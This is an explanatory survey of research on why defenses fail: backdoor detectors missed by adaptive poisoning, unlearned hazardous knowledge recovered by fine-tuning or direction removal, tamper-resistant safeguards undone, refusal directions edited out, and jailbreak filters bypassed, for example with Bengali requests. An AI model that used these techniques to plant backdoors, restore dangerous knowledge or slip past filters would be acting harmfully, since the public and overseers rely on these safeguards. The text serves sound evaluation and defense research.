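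Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest another source for the recognizable features. They attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and got noise-like images. When they added random noise and shifts during the attack and built the change to the image from several resolutions, they got recognizable pictures from the same kind of model. Only the attack was different, so CLIP had not become more robust. Their defense also applies noise, shifts and multiple resolutions to its input, which could make its gradients look meaningful whether or not the classifier is robust.

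Fort has since argued that some successful attacks on the defense shouldn't count as failures, because people see the new class too. At a lecture, he showed two altered images with a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience chose the same classes as the model, labeling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. If people often saw the new class, the bound of 8/255 would be too large for such small pictures, but that would apply to every defense tested at this bound. Two images can't show how often this happens. A better test would show people a random sample of successful attacks on this defense, mixed with attacks on an adversarially trained model.

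## Why do backdoor detectors miss backdoors?

A backdoor detector has to recognize that somebody tampered with the training data or the model, whereas a defense against adversarial examples has to classify an altered image correctly. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can detect tampering without assuming something about the data or the attack. When a detector misses a backdoor, investigators therefore need to identify the detector's assumption and check whether it held.

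### Hats and tennis balls

In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small red square, to about 1% of the training images and labels those images "dog". A model trained on this data tends to classify anything with a red square as a dog. Many detectors treat the poisoned images as outliers and look for them with statistical methods. These methods are guaranteed to work only if the clean data has a known structure, and nobody has a formal description of how photographs are distributed.

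Khaddaj and colleagues built a backdoor out of ordinary-looking data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model toward answering "cat". The altered training images were still correctly labeled, and cats in hats could also appear in a dataset that nobody had tampered with.

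In their tennis ball example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball", even if the model was trained on the original ImageNet with no poisoned data. An attacker could use the ball just like a planted trigger. Hats and tennis balls are both features that predict a label, and they differ only in how they got into the data. A detector that sees only the data can't tell which one an attacker planted.

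In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that a detector with no information about the attacker cannot work against every attacker, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

Cryptographic research identifies another limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's models from those that ordinary training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes backdoors that meet this standard even when the auditor can read every weight. For certain networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the guarantee to auditors with unlimited computing power. But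 Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that in all these constructions the attacker writes the weights directly. These results therefore don't explain why a detector missed a backdoor planted by poisoning data.

### Latent separability

Many detectors look for two clusters among the training images of each class and delete the suspicious one. They assume that backdoored and clean inputs form distinct groups in the internal representations of a model trained on that data, a property called latent separability.

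In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found such clusters for six published attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors they tested, removed 96% to 100% of the poisoned images for each attack.

They then designed two attacks to violate the assumption. Some images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. The training images also carry weakened, varied versions of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full version only on the finished model. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the mislabeled images in one attack and none in the other. After the model was retrained on the cleaned data, the attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

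Qi and colleagues also measured the assumption itself. They used the silhouette score, which on their scale runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. The six ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the two new ones 0.11 and 0.09. So the assumption was much weaker in the cases where SPECTRE failed. Their ablations for one of the attacks show what each change contributed:

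| Mislabeled images that SPECTRE removed | Full trigger in training | Weakened, varied triggers in training |
|---|---|---|
| No correctly labeled images with the trigger | 96.4% | 67.3% |
| As many correctly labeled as mislabeled | 28.0% | 6.9% |

The correct labels did most to hide the poisoned images, but used alone they also reduced the attack's success rate on undefended models from 89.0% to 52.1%. Weakening the triggers brought it back up to 76.5%. As Qi and colleagues raised the number of correctly labeled images from 0 to 200 in steps of 50, the share of mislabeled images that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to 45.3%, 37.1%, 6.9% and finally 0%. This steady decline is good evidence that the correctly labeled images caused SPECTRE to miss the mislabeled ones.

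The separation became weaker, but a classifier given labels for the poisoned images could still partly separate them. Both attacks were much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images than with 150.

At least one miss in this study happened even though the detector's assumption, latent separability, held. Activation Clustering, an older detector, removed none of the poisoned images from an attack called ISSBA. SPECTRE, a better detector that makes the same assumption, removed all of them. That result and the attack's silhouette score of 0.39 indicate that the poisoned and clean images formed two groups, which Activation Clustering failed to find.

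### Small, conflicting and strong triggers

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model and assumes that the trigger is a small, connected patch. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested it on a face recognition model whose trigger was a large pair of sunglasses. The reconstructed patterns did not match the sunglasses in size, shape or color. Even when Veldanda and Garg supplied the identity the attacker had targeted, retraining with these patterns lowered attack success only from 99.98% to 38.09%. When the trigger was a Post-it note on traffic signs, which fits the assumption, Neural Cleanse lowered attack success from 99.82% to 12.39% without being given the target. The two tests used different datasets, so a cleaner comparison would change only the size of the sunglasses.

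Another detector, STRIP, relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. It blends each input with other images and flags the input if the model's output stays the same. Veldanda and Garg tried a trigger that makes a digit classifier output the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The output then depends on the picture as well as the trigger, and STRIP missed 99.22% of the triggered images.

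Some detectors assume that poisoned images conflict with clean ones, whatever the trigger looks like, so that training on the poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean data. This is reasonable when the attacker mislabels images. But Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker can poison images and keep their correct labels, and training on these images may improve accuracy on clean data.

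Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how well a model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps a lot, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes little. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Their detector uses a cheaper approximation and removes the images that contain the strongest feature.

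They justify this assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so there would be no basis for a detector to pick the planted one. This argument works well for finding the feature that is easiest to exploit, but less well for finding tampering, because clean data also has a strongest feature and the detector could delete harmless images. An attacker could also settle for a weaker trigger. Qi and colleagues' attacks would be a natural test of this assumption because they use correctly labeled images meant to weaken the trigger's signal.

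### The review of 183 papers

A detector that depends on an assumption should be tested against attackers who try to violate that assumption. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, checked how often researchers do this. They read 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences, and recorded the threat model, datasets and attacks in each.

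Researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defenses, including 55% of those at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences. These figures don't measure how strong the attacks were. Abad and colleagues also found that 73% of the evaluations relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% included ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five most frequently tested attacks was from 2021.

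Abad and colleagues then re-ran about fifteen defenses that had public code, including detectors as well as methods that clean the data or repair the model. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, combining five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. Only one defense, Metasift, scaled to ImageNet-1K. It kept attack success at 1% or less and accuracy on clean images between roughly 66% and 80%.

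The other defenses failed on ImageNet-1K, some for reasons unrelated to a false assumption about triggers. Several runs hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours or ran out of memory, so they don't show whether the method would have found the backdoor. Other defenses reduced clean accuracy to almost zero, and a low attack success rate isn't evidence that the backdoor was removed when the model no longer works.

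Architecture also affected how well defenses worked. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defense reduced attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. The same problem occurs in language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted the same trigger phrase in two small language models. The backdoor in a Qwen model responded mainly to the rare token "RFC", while the one in a Llama model responded to the common word "per" from the same phrase. A test built around "RFC" could therefore miss the Llama backdoor.

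Unsuitable settings may explain more of the failures than dataset size does. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Metasift's results on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet-1K, support this suspicion. The defense left models with about 12% clean accuracy even when the data wasn't poisoned. Tuning it for CIFAR-100 would show whether the defaults caused the low accuracy.

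Settings might also explain why incompatibility clustering, a detector that assumes poisoned images conflict with clean ones, failed against BadNets. This early attack, which adds a visible patch to images and mislabels them, still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 after the defense. Mislabeled images should conflict with clean ones, so the detector's assumption probably held and the failure probably had another cause.

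A defense may also fail a single run by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defenses.

### The attacker's training settings

Attackers also choose training settings, and a detector may work only for the usual ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested this by planting backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, for two text classification tasks and with three kinds of trigger. They trained some models moderately, with settings close to those used in benchmarks. They trained others aggressively, with a higher learning rate and many more passes through the data, or conservatively, with fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate.

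Three detectors had each found at least 69% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered the three detectors, three triggers and two tasks. In the most extreme case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

Yan and colleagues found a different likely cause for each kind of failure. Two of the detectors search for a trigger by following the gradient of a loss, much as PGD searches for an adversarial example. After aggressive training, the gradient carried almost no information in a wide area around the true trigger. This resembles gradient masking, except that it protects the attacker. After conservative training, the gradient still led to the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so a detector that reached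 the trigger would probably not recognize it.

The third detector is a classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights. It learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, which in this study were all trained with default settings. Aggressive training changed the weights so much that the new models looked unlike any of the examples.

These explanations come from plots, and each could be tested further. Starting the search next to the true trigger would show whether the lost gradient was the only obstacle. A looser threshold should catch the conservatively trained backdoors, though it might also flag clean models. Yan and colleagues suggest training the classifier on models with varied settings, but they didn't test this.

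A change in training settings can also make a detector's assumption false. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, on the assumption that the backdoor uses those neurons. Veldanda and Garg trained a model with the same sunglasses trigger but different settings, and clean images then activated the backdoor's neurons too. The new settings caused fine-pruning to fail by making its assumption false.

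### A refusal detector and a backdoor without refusals

Some detectors for language models depend on what the backdoor does. BEAT, for example, looks for triggers that switch off a model's refusals. It combines each incoming text with a harmful request and measures how much the model's answers change. If the model normally refuses the request but now complies, the text probably contains a trigger.

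The backdoor detector BEAT averaged an AUROC of 99.6% in its developers' tests. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 50%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested BEAT on EmbedX, a backdoor that makes a model misclassify text and doesn't involve refusals. Across six combinations of model and task, AUROC ranged from 34.0% to 92.6%. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, BEAT caught at most 2% of the triggered inputs. It caught only 1% even in the combination with the highest AUROC, because a few clean inputs scored higher than almost all the triggered ones.

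Li and colleagues conclude that BEAT failed because its assumption didn't fit the backdoor. This is plausible, but the models had changed as well as the backdoor. BEAT's developers used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters without this training.

Another of their experiments suggests that the models mattered. They tested BEAT on five small models with a backdoor that does switch off refusals, as BEAT assumes. BEAT did no better than chance on four of them and caught only 2% of triggered inputs on the fifth at the same false alarm rate. So BEAT can fail on small models even when the backdoor fits its assumption. Testing EmbedX on the larger models from the original study would show how much the type of backdoor matters.

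Detectors that use a language model's activations don't depend on refusals, but they rely on other assumptions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), some of these detectors scored over 0.94 AUROC on a simple trigger but close to chance in a harder setting.

### False alarms from a lower learning rate

Detectors can also flag models that have no backdoor. Khilar's detector reads the weights of a small fine-tuned language model without running it. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight differences between the suspect and a clean reference model act on that token. It then compares this value, σ, with the values from pairs of clean models:

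z = (σ − μ) / s

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation for that token across the clean pairs. A very high z suggests that the model learned to react to that token. The alarm threshold is the highest score among clean models that Khilar had set aside.

All the clean models used for calibration had the same training settings. When Khilar tested six other clean models, two trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, so such a model doesn't differ from the reference the way two ordinary clean models differ from each other. The detector flagged these two clean models because of their unusual training setting.

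To test this, Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean model before comparing them. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the test. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the models stayed the same and only the scaling changed. But six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still flag none of six about 9% of the time.

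### Dormant backdoors

Some defenses try to remove a backdoor after training, and researchers usually judge them by whether the original trigger still works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that many backdoors that appear to be removed by this test are still in the model but dormant.

Their first piece of evidence is a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. They identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. Then they compare how these neurons behave in the backdoored model, the repaired model and a clean model. For each layer, they calculate

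[ S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored) ] / [ 1 − S(clean, backdoored) ]

where S measures how similar two models' activations are, and average the result over all layers. A clean model gets 0 and the original backdoored model gets 1. Many repaired models had high coefficients even though the original trigger almost never worked on them.

Zhu and colleagues also searched for a small change to the trigger, at most 0.05 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10, a defense called SAU had reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.26% to 2.09%. The altered triggers raised it back to 91.48%.

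This looks like proof that the backdoor survived, but small changes can also fool models that never had one. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running the same search on clean models:

| Attack success with altered triggers | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
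| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

Most of the revived attack success could therefore come from ordinary adversarial examples. The remaining gap, about 18 points on average and 31 on Tiny ImageNet, is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained. But the defenses might themselves have made the models easier to fool, since they adjust a model using only a small amount of clean data. Applying the same defenses to clean models before attacking them would test this.

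High coefficients don't prove that a backdoor works either, because traces of it can remain after it stops working. Khilar found a model whose backdoor no longer worked at all, but the detector still ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. A backdoor can also work without any changes to the weights that the detector reads. When Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values in a model with a working backdoor, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

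## Why does unlearned knowledge come back?

After unlearning, a language model can do no better than guessing on questions about a topic, then answer most of them correctly again after a little more training. One explanation, as with dormant backdoors, is that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights, but the recovery can have other causes.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a set of historical dates, and its accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 25%. Somebody then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of texts, and accuracy rises to 65%. Each explanation predicts something that investigators can check:

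| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning only suppressed the dates | Accuracy also recovers after training on text that contains none of them |
| The first test used only one question format | Accuracy is higher in another format, without any training |
| Unlearning damaged the model so badly that it failed any test | Accuracy fell on unrelated questions too |
| The new training taught the dates again | A model that never learned the dates improves just as fast |

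More than one explanation can be true of the same model. If a new question format alone brings the answers back, the dates were still in the weights. But if the new training taught the dates again, the unlearning may have worked.

### Training on unrelated text

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies RMU, then a leading unlearning method. RMU trains a model so that its internal representations become noise when it processes text on the unwanted topic. Researchers usually test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks but not itself dangerous. RMU reduced a model's accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%.

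The researchers fine-tuned this model on ten examples from the retain set, which contains texts on ordinary subjects that the model should still know after unlearning. Its accuracy on hundreds of specialized questions rose to 61.6%. Ten texts on ordinary subjects can't teach those answers, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

The researchers ran the same tests on a second unlearning method, NPO, and on a model trained only to refuse hazardous questions. Nobody expects refusal training to remove knowledge, so the refusing model's results show how the tests turn out when knowledge is only suppressed.

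| Accuracy on WMDP biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt at recovery | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read from the inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Certain directions removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The last row involves no training. The researchers removed one direction from each layer's activations while the model ran, and the RMU model answered as well as it had before unlearning. They found these directions by comparing the model with the original, but one direction per layer holds far too little information to supply the answers.

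Reading answers from the inner layers almost completely failed on the RMU model. If the researchers had run only that test, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. NPO held up best in the other tests, but 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the knowledge in all three models.

These results show that RMU doesn't remove knowledge. Its developers' claim assumed an attacker who could only query the model, so the results don't directly refute it. The developers had also reported that fine-tuning on the unlearned material could undo RMU.

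### Training on some facts and testing on others

Retain-set texts can still overlap a little with the test. General biology might help a model rule out a wrong option, for instance. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test based on a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removed the answer, the weights would look the same on average whichever year was correct. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

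I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Researchers have to estimate this, because nobody can compute it for a real model. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the model the test facts. The facts are unlearned as plain text and tested as multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method that only disrupts one format would not pass.

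Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested on facts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned in its original training. This covers versions in which unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%.

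The recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses scores about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. That is 28 of the original model's 35 points above guessing, or about 80%, so most of the knowledge still came back.

Deeb and Roger also checked their test on invented people with random birth years. They first took a model that had never seen these birth years and retrained it on some of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, so learning some birth years hardly helps with others. They then built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught the birth years to the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. This second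 check resembles planting an adversarial example to see whether an attack finds it.

A failure to recover knowledge is harder to interpret. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. When Deeb and Roger used ordinary unlearning on birthdays they had just taught a model, the recovery rate for two of the three methods was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. They suspect that recently taught facts are easier to erase than facts from the original training. If so, testing unlearning on fictional facts, as is common, makes methods look better than they are.

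### Models that never learned the facts

Deeb and Roger had a model that had never seen the birthdays, but they had no such model for real knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several from scratch. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords related to biological threats, which made up about 8% of the main training data. For some versions, they then ran a classifier on part of the flagged material and restored the documents it classified as harmless. The filtered models and an unfiltered one for comparison each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

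O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. Any model should eventually learn the subject from such text, so the useful comparison is how quickly it does. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The researchers report that this is more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

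If an unlearned model recovers the knowledge within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning and a comparable model trained on filtered data doesn't, the fine-tuning can't have taught the unlearned model most of what it recovered. The two models must have the same size and the same fine-tuning, since a higher learning rate alone could speed up recovery.

Filtering by keyword also removes harmless biology, and a model without that background may learn the subject more slowly. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, which suggests they lacked the facts more than the ability to use them.

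### Low scores from damaged models

RMU often makes a model produce gibberish when a question touches the unwanted topic. A multiple-choice test that compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D can't distinguish this from ignorance. Łucki and colleagues searched for prefixes, text placed before a question, that would restore the RMU model's answers. They found that fluency and knowledge could return separately. Some prefixes made the model fluent again, but its answers were confident and often wrong. The prefixes that restored the most accuracy didn't always restore normal conversation.

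Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on ordinary subjects also fell to 25%. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates. Even severe damage to a model's performance is therefore not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

A score below guessing level is no better than a score at guessing level, because a model could get every question wrong only if it still had the information needed to avoid the right answers.

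### Dominant directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose a reason why suppression is so easy to undo. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. These points vary a lot along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along the many others. The researchers measured how much of the change along each direction retraining reversed:

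recovery along direction k = ⟨h_unlearned − h_retrained, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_unlearned − h_original, v_k⟩

Here h is the representation at each stage, v_k is the direction, and the brackets measure how far a change goes in that direction. A value of 1 means retraining completely reversed the change.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less along the minor ones. A simplified mathematical model gives a similar pattern:

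recovery along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If c σ_k² T is 3 for a dominant direction, 95% of the change is reversed. A direction with a tenth of the variance recovers only 26% in the same time.

These measurements show a correlation. To test the explanation, Xiao and colleagues changed the unlearning loss to act mainly on the minor components. They tried this change with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. They also combined the change with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient instead. The table gives accuracy on cybersecurity questions after Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The original model scored 57.6%.

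| Accuracy after retraining | Standard version | New loss | CIR | New loss and CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |

On its own, the new loss lowered accuracy by only 0.7 and 3.8 points, which is weak support for the explanation. Added to CIR, it lowered accuracy by another 7.2 and 5.6 points. CIR also avoids the dominant components, so its large effect on MLP Breaking fits the explanation too. But CIR damaged the models' general abilities much less, so the versions differ in more than the directions they changed. The 31.6% also comes from testing against one standard attack, and an attack designed for the new method might recover more.

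### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

For an open-weight model, fine-tuning is a real attack as well as a diagnostic test, because anyone can download the weights and train them further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a defense called TAR, which applies the idea of adversarial training to weights. During training, the program repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves little:

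min_θ λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low if the model still performs badly on the unwanted topic after the attack, and L_retain is low if the model keeps its other abilities. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims hundreds. Across 26 attacks, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions averaged 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% with no defense. With TAR's initial unlearning step but no simulated attacks, the average was 61.6%, so most of the resistance came from the simulated attacks. TAR also reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%.

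In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defense that pushes a model's representations of harmful questions toward random noise. They used the developers' models and code, and at first changed only the order of the training examples. The RepNoise code had not shuffled the examples, so every run of an attack gave the same result. With shuffling, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates.

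They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The TAR paper had reported accuracy near guessing for two of them and about 45% for the third, but each exceeded 60% in at least one of the new runs. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so they were probably accurate for the runs they described. But an attacker can try several times, so the best result matters more than the result of any single run.

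*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had reported this sensitivity in an appendix. With one random seed, the defense withstood three passes through the attack data, but with another it failed after one pass at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how a single seed can also mislead a comparison between defenses. After one fine-tuning attack, the harmfulness scores for three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with RepNoise and 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 with a defense called BECON. RepNoise looks better with the first seed and clearly worse with the other two.

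About 75% of the test questions in the RepNoise evaluation also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. That overlap could make the defense look stronger, because it had trained on the test questions, or the attack look stronger, because fine-tuning taught the model the answers. Qi and colleagues avoided the second possibility by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which could not have taught the model to answer harmful questions. The model still largely went back to answering them.

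### Why TAR sometimes held

Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few steps of these attacks, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up. They suspected that these steps damaged the model so badly that the rest of the attack could not succeed. To test this, they changed the learning rate schedule so that training began more gently. The spike in loss mostly disappeared, and the attack consistently restored most of the accuracy.

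This resembles gradient masking, since TAR disrupted the attacker's search while the knowledge remained. Consistent with this explanation, Tamirisa and colleagues report that when accuracy on the unwanted topic stayed low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was also low. They consider the wider loss acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable for a practical safeguard, but it means a low score after an attack isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

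Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set also restored most of the accuracy on the biology questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR had not unlearned the subject. The retain set contains biology texts, though, which may have taught the model some of the answers. Running the same training on a model that had never learned the unwanted material would test for this.

The first public TAR model's score also depended on the question format. It scored about 25% when the evaluation compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's chat format and had GPT-4o or people read its full answers, accuracy exceeded 45%. They had not trained the model further, so it must already have had the knowledge.

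### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the format problem to their data. The general instructions that the model was supposed to retain contained a significant amount of the material it was supposed to forget. When they cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings, the problem disappeared. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the data. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new model no longer depended on the format in this way, but found that it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

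The developers also found that a software library had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used only orders of examples that had also occurred during TAR's training. After fixing this, they too saw widely varying results at 1,000 steps, but the defense held consistently for 500. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the original claim but don't directly test the narrower claim about 500 steps.

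Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varies when an attacker trains only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Only two of the 28 attacks in the original evaluation used this approach, and both largely succeeded. Such failures are easy to miss in an average. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only about 28%.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

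Some attacks on open-weight models need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of open-weight safeguards should include them, because changing a model's prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested one such attack in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. The attack edits the weights to remove a direction associated with refusals. They trained their own refusal versions of TAR and of SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

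On a benchmark called BeaverTails, the attack raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. But the researchers tried 96 edited versions of each model and counted a success if any of them gave a harmful answer, while the unedited model had only one attempt. They also report results for a single edit:

| Harmful answers on BeaverTails | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
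| No edit | 2% | 5% |
| One edit, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| One edit, chosen on separate questions | 58% | 6% |
| Any of 96 edits | 73% | 26% |

The attack clearly works against SEAM, where one well-chosen edit was enough. For TAR, most of the increase came from having many attempts, so a fair comparison would give the unedited model 96 attempts too. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search against TAR, so that result is hard to use.

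TAR's lower figures may also partly reflect damage to the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues' TAR model scored 47.4% on general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the original model, and a less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge would count as harmful.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that these safeguards leave harmful knowledge in the model. They are probably right, but refusal training was never meant to remove that knowledge, and Tamirisa and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning attacks. To test whether TAR's unlearning version removes knowledge, researchers would need to apply the same kind of edit to that version and to a model trained without the relevant data. If only the TAR model began to answer correctly, the knowledge must have been in its weights.

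## Why do jailbreak filters fail after near-perfect test results?

A filter only has to recognize and block harmful requests or answers, not remove harmful knowledge from the model. Many filters work almost perfectly in tests but miss most attacks by someone trying to get past them.

### How filters work and how researchers score them

Input filters check the user's request, and output filters check the model's answer. Simple filters look for one suspicious property. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as a string of random characters. Most newer filters are classifiers trained on examples of harmful and harmless text.

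*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains filters against jailbreaks. The company starts with a list of rules about which content is allowed, and its Claude models use these rules to generate a large set of sample requests and answers. Anthropic translates some of them into other languages, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains an input filter and an output filter on the resulting data. Like other classifiers, these filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

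An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and the model then gives a harmful answer:

attack success rate = P(attack passes the filter) × P(harmful answer | attack passes)

A low rate may therefore be due entirely to the model, as it was for the text-only filter that Zhang and colleagues tested. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both factors for filters placed around a Llama model. Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta, let through all 315 harmful requests written in Bengali. Only 4.4% of them got a harmful answer, the same rate as without a filter.

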